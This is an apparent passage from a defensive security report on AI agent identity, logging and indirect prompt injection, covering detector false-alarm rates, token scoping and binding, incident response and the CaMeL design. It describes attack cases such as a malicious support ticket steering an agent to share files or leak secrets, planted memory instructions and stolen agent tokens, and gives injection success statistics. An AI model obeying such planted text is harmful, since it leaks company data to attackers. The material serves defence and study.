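Since April, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore has been able to issue credentials with delegated identity, which let an agent act under a traceable grant from a user. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes exchanging a user's token for a narrower one that carries both the user's identity and the agent's. This helps investigators only if the service that receives the token writes both identities to its log. *AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw* (2026), an October article from the API directory APIs.io, says that Bedrock's record has no delegated identity, but the "record" is APIs.io's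 own catalogue entry for Bedrock, not an audit log. That entry scores Bedrock's public interfaces and has no page for AgentCore's.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) gives the most complete example, a single CloudTrail event that contains the user, the coding agent (Amp), the agent's session number, the laptop's serial number, the source address and the time. An investigator could use the session number to open the conversation and see why the agent made the request.

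To get that record, Steele combined a new AWS feature with a custom identity provider and a Mac program that picks up the session numbers coding agents leave in their environment variables. He calls the agent detection "best-effort" and says he hasn't closely reviewed the demonstration's AI-written code. The example shows that CloudTrail can hold such a record, but it doesn't show that most companies' logs do.

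On December 1, AWS also announced "IAM for agents", which is meant to give every agent its own verifiable identity. It is too early to plan around, because AWS hadn't yet explained how it would work or given a release date, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

Microsoft records more about its own assistant, Copilot. According to Microsoft, a Copilot audit record contains the user, the time, and the conversation thread and message identifiers. It also lists the resources Copilot opened, and a field called XPIADetected marks any in which Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection, which it calls a cross-prompt injection. But the agent in the invented case runs on AWS, so its access to SharePoint would not create a Copilot record.

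Other agents can appear in the logs of Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The sign-in log has a filter for agents, but the audit log records their activity under older categories. Microsoft explains that actions by an agent's user account, for instance, appear as user events, so an investigator has to check the agentType property to see that the "user" is an agent. Existing alert rules don't cover the new agentType values, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*. A company may therefore have evidence of an attack in its logs but get no alert.

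When an agent acts for a person in Entra, investigators need to know the identities of both. Red Canary, a security company, notes that the agent's authority is the overlap between its own permissions and the user's roles. A team that knows only one identity could overestimate what an attacker was able to reach.

Google Workspace logs can show who shared a Drive file and with whom. In Google Cloud, the Data Access logs that would show someone reading a stored secret are off by default for most services. Salesforce's detailed record of API calls, which includes the account, application and IP address, requires Event Monitoring, a paid add-on. These fields are enough to trace a stolen token, as Cloudflare's timeline of the Drift theft shows, but they help much less with an agent steered by injected instructions, because the session and the text behind each request normally stay on the agent's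 platform.

### Signals and their false alarms

The clearest sign of a stolen credential is its use from an unfamiliar address. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, raises a high-severity finding when credentials issued to an EC2 server are used outside AWS. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes this finding only for EC2, so it may not cover AgentCore roles, the kind stolen in AgentCorruption. Elastic has a separate rule for AgentCore roles, which is a better fit for detecting their theft.

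Ordinary work can set off the EC2 finding if a company routes its cloud traffic through an office gateway or VPN. AWS lets customers suppress alerts for a known address. *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* warns that GuardDuty then ignores those alerts when it looks for multistage attacks, so each exception should be as narrow as possible. None of these alerts would catch the invented attack, because the agent makes every request from its usual address.

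Bulk queries are another sign of theft, as when the Drift attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases. Salesforce's Threat Detection raises an "API Anomaly" event when an account's API use departs from its normal pattern, but a data migration or a new integration can look the same. GuardDuty's AI Protection has a related finding for unusual amounts of text going into or out of AI models. It is meant to catch attackers who run up a customer's bill, but a batch of long contracts might also trigger it.

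Such rules need time to build a baseline of normal activity. GuardDuty takes 7 to 14 days to do this for AI activity, according to Classmethod's Japanese test report, *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた*. An agent deployed a week ago may not have a baseline yet.

A steered agent may also use services in an order it has never used before. GuardDuty's Extended Threat Detection links suspicious events into one "attack sequence", but only within a single AWS account. In the invented case, it could use the password request but not the ticket, the document or the shared file. The company would have to collect all four logs in its own system and write its own detection rule.

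Ordinary work often produces new sequences too. An agent with eight connected services can use four different ones in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 orders, most of which will be new at first. PromptArmor found that connectors also keep changing, and each new tool can produce a new but harmless sequence.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* is a narrower rule of this type. It alerts when someone creates a Bedrock agent with a personal or root login. Elastic advises the analyst to check whether the same identity set up the agent within the next hour, and expects false alarms when developers create agents with personal credentials.

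The pattern most specific to indirect prompt injection is an agent reading outside text and then taking an outward action in the same session. For Copilot, a team could write a rule that alerts when Copilot opens a document marked by Microsoft's XPIADetected field and then sends something outside. Without that field, the rule would fire constantly for a support agent, whose job is to read strangers' tickets and answer them. Even with the field, a security bulletin that quotes an attack might trigger it. A company can also use this pattern to block the action instead of reporting it.

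AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists a finding for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker submits the malicious prompt to the model, but none for indirect prompt injection. The direct-injection finding requires a separate AWS filter, and its default severity is low.

A planted decoy credential gives a much clearer signal. Canarytokens, a free service from the security firm Thinkst, can generate an AWS key that has no use except to alert its owner when anyone tries it. The company could leave one in the SharePoint folder that the support agent searches. False alarms come mostly from secret scanners that test every key they find, or from curious employees. But the decoy won't trigger an alert if the attacker takes only the document.

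### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose the company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true alarms and 0.01 × 99,990, or about 1,000, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

An analyst would open about 112 alarms for each attack found. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the day's alarms would take 84 hours, enough work for more than ten full-time analysts.

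The detector has to raise fewer false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only 9 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, or about 0.009%. A higher detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 10 attacks would add only one true alarm.

A second detector can reduce the number of alarms. If it also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 8 true and 10 false alarms remain each day, which is few enough for people to review. But the errors may not be independent. If unusually long text confuses both detectors, for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

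### How detectors performed in tests

Published detection rates are hard to use without the false-alarm rate. Perplexity's figure for its BrowseSafe filter, for example, doesn't indicate how many alarms a company would have to review.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless tool results. The table shows its results on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. The last column shows how many false alarms each rate would produce in 100,000 harmless sessions, treating each session as one AgentDojo task.

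| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks it would stop | Per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 69,100 |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 59,800 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3,100 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged because an agent usually reads several results per task, and one false alarm is enough to stop the task. The zero for Horizon-Labs is encouraging but inconclusive, because AgentDojo has only 97 harmless tasks. A detector could stop none of them and still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. Confirming a rate near 0.009% would take tens of thousands of harmless sessions.

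A detector that rarely flags ordinary text may still flag many harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool results in τ-bench, another set of agent tasks. The two Prompt Guard 2 models, which Meta released in 2025, flagged at most 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless results, but newer detectors aren't consistently better on this measure.

Some tests make detection look easier than it is. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers meant to detect injections from a model's internal activity. In the usual test, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked sessions. A probe can then score well by measuring how far the conversation has gone or how much text the agent has just read. In real use, harmless text with the same features would set off false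 alarms.

The count of successful attacks can also depend heavily on how success is measured. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded sessions in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent sent to the tool. Investigators face the same problem when a log records that an agent shared a file but not with whom.

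Results are better for reconstructing an attack afterwards. *AgentTracer* (2026) uses an agent's execution logs to map what the agent did and why, then looks for actions that don't fit the user's request. On 300 logs from each of two test sets, it found 97% of injections and recovered 90% of the attack path on average. In one comparison, OpenAI's Codex found 93% of injections but recovered only 46% of the path.

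*AgentTracer* sometimes fails when the same thing appears under two names, which is likely to happen more often when the logs come from different companies. For example, SharePoint might list a document by an identifier while the agent's trace uses its title. Agents also stray from requests when there is no attack, and these mistakes can look like part of one. The method needs the agent's own trace, so four service logs alone would not be enough.

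### Injected instructions on the public web

The 10 malicious sessions in the example are an assumption, and there is little public evidence on the true number. Google reports on its security blog that it searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

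Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were commands to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found few advanced attacks and little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

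Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure measures only attempts, because a web archive doesn't record whether an agent read a page or obeyed it. Google gives no count for either month, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Google and the security company Forcepoint both looked for injections on the web, and neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools, not just isolated experiments.

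These searches miss most of the entry points used in attacks on connected agents. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, so it doesn't contain support tickets, emails or shared documents. The November study of hidden text on GitHub covered one of those gaps, but it also counted only attempts. To estimate how many of its own sessions are malicious, a company would have to examine a random sample of its agents' traces. If 10 in 100,000 sessions were malicious, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

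## Limiting what an agent's credentials can do

Any detector will miss some attacks, so a company also has to limit what an attacker can do before someone notices. The support agent in the invented case has access to Salesforce, SharePoint, AWS and Google Drive. An attacker could misuse that access by submitting a ticket that steers the agent or by copying the agent's credentials. Most of the available measures work much better against copied credentials than against a malicious ticket.

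| Measure | Against a steered agent | Against a stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes and roles | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| A separate identity for each agent | Limits the damage if each identity has its own permissions | Same, and the company can cut off one agent alone |
| Short-lived tokens | No effect | Shortens the thief's access |
| Tokens bound to one service | No effect on calls to that service | Stops use at other services |
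| Tokens bound to one client | No effect | Stops use without the client's private key |
| Network address limits | No effect | Stops use from other networks |
| A gateway that holds the credentials | Helps only if it also blocks requests | Leaves nothing on the agent worth stealing except its access to the gateway |

### Narrow scopes and roles

Suppose the support agent runs with the rights of an employee who can open 20,000 documents in SharePoint, but its work requires only the 400 in one product folder. Microsoft's Files.Read.All scope lets it read all 20,000. Limiting its access to that folder would protect the other 19,600 if the agent read a ticket containing malicious instructions or someone stole its token.

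Ordinary scopes are often too coarse to limit an agent's access precisely. AuthZed, which sells permission software, points out that a scope defines what an agent can do in theory but can't determine which particular record it should touch. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more specific access, such as permission to read a named folder. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, presents the extension as a response to coarse scopes. The extension helps only where the service supports it.

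A company can also limit an agent's access each time it looks something up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise restricting each query to the user's own permissions through the company's existing access system, and filtering the results before they reach the model. Instructing the model to withhold restricted records is no substitute, because an attacker can get it to ignore the instruction. This advice matters most for agents that run under a shared account, since an agent that runs with an employee's own permissions is already limited in roughly this way.

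### How much permission agents don't need

The figures from 2025 and 2026 include no good estimate of how much of agents' access is unnecessary. Pynt found that 72% of 281 MCP setups exposed a sensitive capability, but this doesn't show how many of them needed it. PromptArmor counted new scopes on connectors, which doesn't measure unnecessary access either, and Mandiant reported overly broad integrations "often" but gave no number. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists excessive permissions among 38 threats to MCP systems. It includes only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in production, so the entry is evidence that the problem is real, but not of how common it is.

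Surveys of company policy don't show whether companies limit what their agents' credentials can do. Pogorelec quotes McKinsey figures that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance, but a company without a governance programme may still have given its agents narrow roles.

A company can measure its own excess by comparing the permissions it granted with those the agent used. If the support agent has 40 permissions and used 9 in the past 90 days, the unused share is

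1 − 9/40 = 77.5%

This is a starting point for review, not a list of permissions to delete. Permissions needed only for a job that runs once a year would look unused, while those used by an agent steered by an attacker would count as legitimately used. Permission to read a product name also counts as much in the percentage as permission to read every stored password.

### A separate identity for each agent

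If 40 agents share one Salesforce account, that account needs every permission that any of them requires. An attacker who uses a malicious ticket to steer one agent can then reach records meant for the other 39, and disabling the account in response stops all 40 agents. With separate accounts, the company can give each agent only the permissions it needs and disable only the compromised agent's account.

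In the same post, NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. It finds that people instead commonly share their personal credentials with agents, or run an agent on a laptop under their own account. The agent can then impersonate the user, and the company can't tell afterwards whether the user or the agent acted.

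Registering every agent by hand is impractical when a platform starts and stops thousands of them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a proposal co-written by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, instead has an administrator configure a service once to trust the agent platform. The platform then signs a statement naming one agent, and the service issues a token according to its own policy, even if it has never seen that agent before.

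The proposal covers agents that act on their own behalf and leaves access on behalf of a user to other schemes. It also makes the platform's signing key very valuable to a thief, who could presumably use it to pose as any agent on the platform. The proposal is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth.

### Short-lived tokens

If an access token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. That is enough time for an automated attack, since the Drift attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. A thief who needed a valid token for that long would succeed with 94% of one-hour tokens stolen at random moments, and still with 33% of five-minute tokens.

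The refresh token matters more, because a thief who has it and whatever the service requires to identify the client can keep renewing access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires refresh token rotation for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop. With rotation, each renewal returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same token, the second attempt fails and alerts the authorization server to the theft.

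Under the main authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, and MCP servers shouldn't request one as a condition of access. A cautious company can therefore make the employee sign in again for each long task, or let the agent work overnight and accept that a lasting credential exists.

### Tokens bound to one service

MCP ties each token to one server through the following steps, of which the employee sees only a login page and an approval screen:

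1. It contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client sends the employee to that authorization server, adding the MCP server's address as a "resource indicator", which states where it will use the token.
3. After she approves, the client receives a temporary code. It checks that the code came from the authorization server it chose at the start.
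4. The client exchanges the code for a token and names the MCP server again.
5. The MCP server checks that the token was issued for it before doing any work.

The resource indicator binds a token to its intended server only if the authorization server supports it. The client has to send the indicator whether or not it is supported, so its presence in a request is little evidence that the token is bound. If the token doesn't name its intended server, the MCP server must confirm some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

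The check in step 3 guards against a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server tricks the client into sending that server a code issued by a legitimate one. This check also has a gap, because the client proceeds if the authorization server neither identifies itself in the reply nor advertises that it will. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future revision is expected to make the identifier mandatory. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts the client's check among six refinements in the July revision, all of which apply established OAuth practice.

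MCP also bans token passthrough. Suppose the support agent uses an MCP server that looks up customers in Salesforce. The agent's token is for the MCP server, which must get a separate token from Salesforce's authorization server instead of forwarding the agent's. A thief who takes the agent's token therefore can't use it directly at Salesforce, but a thief could still take the second token from the MCP server.

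None of this would have stopped the ticket in the invented case, because the agent uses each token only where it is valid.

### Tokens bound to one client or one network

A bearer token works for anyone who has it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, ties the token to a private key. The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server records the public key in the token. With each request, the client sends a short message containing the request's address and time, signed with the private key. The service rejects the request if the signature is missing or doesn't match, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it.

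NIST says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. MCP's basic rules still use bearer tokens, and Shen and colleagues list the lack of built-in token binding for sessions among its weaknesses. DPoP also fails if the attacker gets the private key. An intruder inside a vendor's servers, as at Drift, might copy the key along with the tokens or have the vendor's software sign requests, unless separate hardware protects the key.

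Restricting a credential to certain IP addresses requires no new cryptography, and it stopped an attacker who tried to use a token stolen from Drift at Okta. The restriction is weaker for agents on a hosted platform, where other customers' agents may share the same addresses. A thief who can send requests through that platform may therefore get past it.

### Letting the identity provider approve each link

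When an employee connects Claude to Asana, a project management service, the two services create a direct link. This link is normally invisible to her company's identity provider, which she uses to log in to both. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a scheme, known as Cross-App Access, that would make such links visible to the identity provider.

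The scheme builds on OAuth token exchange, in which a program presents one token to an authorization server and receives another, usually for a different service or with fewer permissions. AgentCore's on-behalf-of exchange also works this way. Cross-App Access adds the company's decision in the middle:

1. The employee signs in to Claude through her identity provider, and Claude receives a signed statement of who she is.
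2. Claude returns that statement to the identity provider and asks for access to Asana.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If it allows the link, it signs a grant that names the employee, Claude's registration at Asana and Asana's authorization server.
4. Claude presents the grant to Asana and proves that it is the client named there.
5. Asana checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token, possibly with fewer scopes than the grant allows.

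The employee sees no separate consent screen. Asana shouldn't issue a refresh token, so Claude has to return to the identity provider for a new grant once the old grant expires. This lets an administrator end future access from one place. Someone who steals only Asana's access token loses access when the token expires, but that may take a while. The token in the draft's example response lasts 24 hours.

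Theft of Claude's refresh token for the identity provider is more dangerous, because Claude may be able to exchange that token for grants to every approved service. The thief would also have to authenticate as Claude, since Parecki and colleagues say that only clients able to keep a secret should use the scheme. A break-in at the agent's vendor could expose both the token and the secret.

The identity provider can block the support team's agent from connecting to Google Drive, so that no ticket can steer the agent into using Drive through that connection. But if the identity provider allows the connection, it cannot distinguish a request prompted by an employee from one prompted by a stranger's ticket.

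### Adoption by late 2026

MCP has adopted the scheme as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which was declared stable in June 2026 with Okta as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic supported it in Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft supported it in Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it in their services at launch. Okta (2026) names Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot among the customers in the Claude beta.

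Claude's version has since left beta and added support for Datadog, Notion and Slack, according to WorkOS, which sells login software to developers. The Agentic AI Foundation says the clients Cursor and Docker are also adopting the scheme. The extension is labeled "stable", but individual products' support for it may be unfinished. Atlassian, for instance, described its own as a private beta. The launch list left out Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and Salesforce, which appear in many of the attacks and breaches of 2025 and 2026.

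The underlying IETF document is still a draft. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on November 22. Products can use a draft, but developers may have to change them if a later version differs.

Central approval also makes it easier to connect too many services. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an IT engineer whose company connected 2,000 employees through Okta with "zero extra steps". This saves a lot of work, but an employee who would have connected two services by hand may start with ten. Administrators should approve connections by job rather than turn on every service for everyone, because each extra service can multiply the paths for stealing data.

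### Gateways

A gateway is a program between agents and the services they use. For example, when an agent asks to read a Salesforce ticket, the gateway adds the Salesforce credential, sends the request and returns the result. The agent never receives the credential, so a planted instruction to print its keys can reveal only the agent's gateway login. If the agents in the GitHub workflow attacks had reached their model providers through a gateway, they would have had no provider keys to leak.

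A gateway uses a key on the agent's behalf and never hands it over. Some designs that look like gateways give much less protection. AgentCore Identity, for example, kept keys out of the agent's code, but AgentCore's default role could retrieve them.

The gateway can still carry out harmful requests for the agent. If the ticket tells the agent to share a file, the gateway will add a valid Drive credential to the request as usual. Besides hiding the credential, the company can usefully set a rule that makes the gateway refuse to share files outside the organisation, and have it log requests to every service in one place.

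A gateway that serves 200 agents, each using six services, may hold 1,200 credentials. Like the Drift attacker, someone who breaks into it gains access to many accounts without having to steer any agent. A company can reduce that risk by running separate gateways for different departments, binding the stored tokens to each gateway's private key, and having services accept them only from that gateway's address. The address limit works much better for a gateway, whose address stays fixed, than for a laptop.

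### Where the standards work stands

NIST is still deciding what guidance to give on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how companies should identify agents, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Identiverse's conference programme *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and mentions a planned demonstration project.

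The August post drew on those responses. The series continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), lists the project as soliciting comments. The centre has released a summary of the responses and an online resource hub, but says a draft project description is still to come. Companies can't wait for this project before choosing how their agents log in.

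More general guidance from NIST is already available. On September 15, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens, probably the document its August post mentions as a draft. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

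The protocols are less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for agent authorization, both called AAuth. One has gone to the OpenID Foundation and the other would extend OAuth, while an IETF group is working on a third approach. Flanagan's list of what a complete system might need starts with the agent's purpose, which covers what it is trying to do, for whom and within what limits. Ordinary scopes don't express this. If a service could check whether sharing a file was part of answering a ticket, it would have a reason to refuse to share the file with an outside address. Someone would still have to record the purpose before the agent read the attacker's text, or the attacker could influence the recorded purpose too.

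### The first hour after a suspected compromise

Suppose an analyst sees that the support agent has shared a file with an unknown address. The analyst doesn't yet know whether someone only steered the agent or also stole its credentials, so the response has to cover both. The company has to cut off access before it replaces any secrets, because a thief who still has access can read the new ones as soon as they're created.

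1. **Stop the agent.** Switch off its schedule and anything that starts it automatically, and save its trace and memory before changing them. Remove the outside address from the Drive file straight away, since the stranger can keep reading the file after the agent stops.
2. **Revoke the refresh tokens at each provider.** For this agent, that means Salesforce, Microsoft and Google. Removing the connections from the agent platform is not enough. Some services also keep accepting an access token until it expires, so check whether each one can cancel those too.
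3. **End the cloud sessions.** AWS can't recall one set of temporary role credentials, but an administrator can make the role refuse every session that began before a chosen time. Restarted software will get new credentials, so the agent must stay off until someone has removed the permissions that the attacker used.
4. **Rotate every secret the agent could read.** The trace may show only one password request, but a thief with the role's credentials could have read others without the agent. Change the database password, update the programs that need it, and then test that the old one fails. Such a test could have caught Cline's mistake with its npm token.
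5. **Check the agent's memory.** As ZombieAgent and AgentCorruption showed, planted instructions can survive both a new conversation and new credentials. Restore a copy from before the attack or remove the entries written since.
6. **Look for new grants.** Search each service for approved applications, API keys, user accounts, forwarding rules and shared links that appeared after the hostile ticket. Cancelling the old credentials doesn't affect any of these.

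An hour is realistic for one agent that uses four services if the company already has a list of the agent's credentials and knows who can revoke each one. Without that list, the company will spend most of the hour finding them. If 40 agents share an account, the company will also have to decide whether to stop all 40, and it is better to consider that before an attack.

### Why disabling the employee's account may not be enough

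Disabling an employee's account, a common first reaction when her agent misbehaves, may not cut off the agent's access. If IT blocks her at the identity provider, she can't log in again, but the refresh token that Salesforce issued to the agent platform may keep working. The token is for a direct connection between the two services, and the identity provider may have no record of that connection. Suspending her Salesforce account too is more likely to stop the token, but the company should still revoke it and confirm that it no longer works.

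Some credentials don't depend on the employee's account. If the agent uses a shared service account, an API key or an AWS role, blocking the employee leaves the agent's access in place. The same is true of a connector that an administrator authorised once for the whole company.

Cross-App Access narrows this gap because the identity provider can refuse to issue new grants once IT blocks her. But if a grant issued just before the block is valid for five minutes, a client could use it just before it expires to get an access token that lasts 24 hours, the lifetime in the draft's example. Access could then continue for 24 hours and five minutes after the block, unless the service cancels the token. With a one-hour token, the limit would be 65 minutes.

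## Controlling what untrusted text can make an agent do

Most limits on credentials do little against a malicious ticket. A company can also use training and filters to make the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but these only lower the odds of a successful attack. Some newer designs instead restrict what the agent can do once it has read that text, which blocks certain attacks even when the model doesn't detect them.

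### How often models still follow planted text

Recent models resist injection well on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

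Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no defence beyond the model's own training. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them, Claude Fable 5 followed 1.5%, and the older GPT-4.1 followed 36.1%. The researchers took their attacks from a fixed benchmark and warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

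How often injections succeed depends as much on the safeguards around a model and how the attack reaches it as on the model itself. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8, working in a browser with its reasoning mode on, followed 31.5% of injection attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Newer models aren't always more resistant. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed into the chat but worse against those arriving through tools and outside content, as a malicious ticket would.

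### Why a low rate adds up

An attacker can send more than one ticket. In the earlier example, a hundred tickets with a 1% chance each gave a 63% chance of at least one success. For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real attempts aren't fully independent. The table compares the formula with Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

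| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

At 100 attempts, the measured rate is well below what the formula predicts, probably because nearly every version of an attack fails on some tasks, while other tasks are compromised early. An attacker who keeps trying still succeeds more often than not. For Opus 5, where the attack success rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts, the formula gives about 13% within 100. The true figure may be lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

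Agents resist repeated prompt injection attempts better in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1%.

Willison (2026) discusses an email agent, also running on Opus 4.6, that withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He takes this as a sign that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage. With no successes in 6,000 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.05%, and the rate for a new kind of attack can't be estimated from this result.

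Filters can also block too much. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against instructions planted in MCP tool descriptions. A detector that looks for instructions flagged 85.53% of harmless descriptions, perhaps because such descriptions normally tell the model what to do. Three defences still let more than 55% of attacks through when GPT-4o used GitHub's MCP server. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 55% figure is weak evidence about current agents, but a newer agent wouldn't fix the detector's false alarms.

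### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the ticket

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An instruction in that text can distort the quarantined model's output, but it can't make that model send a message or open a file.

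CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, explains the main parts:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This program is the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value. The privileged model doesn't see it.
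4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In the IdentityMesh scenario, an employee asked her assistant to process support tickets and prepare replies. With CaMeL, the plan would be to fetch a ticket, have the quarantined model extract the problem, search Notion for a fix and save a draft reply. The plan would not include posting to GitHub, and no text in the ticket could add that step.

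Suppose the employee does want a GitHub post, and asks the agent to describe the bug and any known fix in a public issue. The plan now includes the step the attacker needs. Hidden text in the ticket could make the quarantined model return "customer passwords" as the search term, so that Notion supplies confidential pages. The labels would then have to stop the leak:

| Step | Who may read the result | Outcome |
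|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | The customer and support staff | Allowed |
| Extract a search term | The customer and support staff | The term may be the attacker's choice |
| Search Notion | Support staff | Allowed, because staff may read these pages |
| Write a summary of the ticket and pages | Support staff | The summary may contain secrets |
| Post it in a public GitHub issue | Anyone could read the issue | Refused |

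The interpreter blocks the post because the public isn't on the summary's list of readers, so it doesn't need to detect the attack. It would also block a legitimate post containing a harmless fix from the same Notion pages, and the employee would then have to approve an exception or leave the Notion material out.

An attacker can still exploit the plan and the labels in some cases. If a plan refunds customers whose tickets report a double charge, a false ticket can trigger the refund without changing the plan. The interpreter can also mislabel a value as trusted. Suppose a plan marks every case as routine and changes it to urgent only if the ticket contains a certain word. When the word is missing, the case stays routine because of the ticket's contents, but the interpreter may still label that value as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who relay this criticism from other researchers,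 say their own extension of CaMeL inherits the flaw.

### CaMeL's results and costs

AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks also used to test detectors, measures both successful attacks and completed work. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attack goal from the same environment. Peters-Gill and colleagues created MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools among specialist agents under a coordinating agent. Running CaMeL separately in each agent cut the average rate of successful attacks on five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. They switched off all label policies, so the reduction came entirely from fixing the plans in advance.

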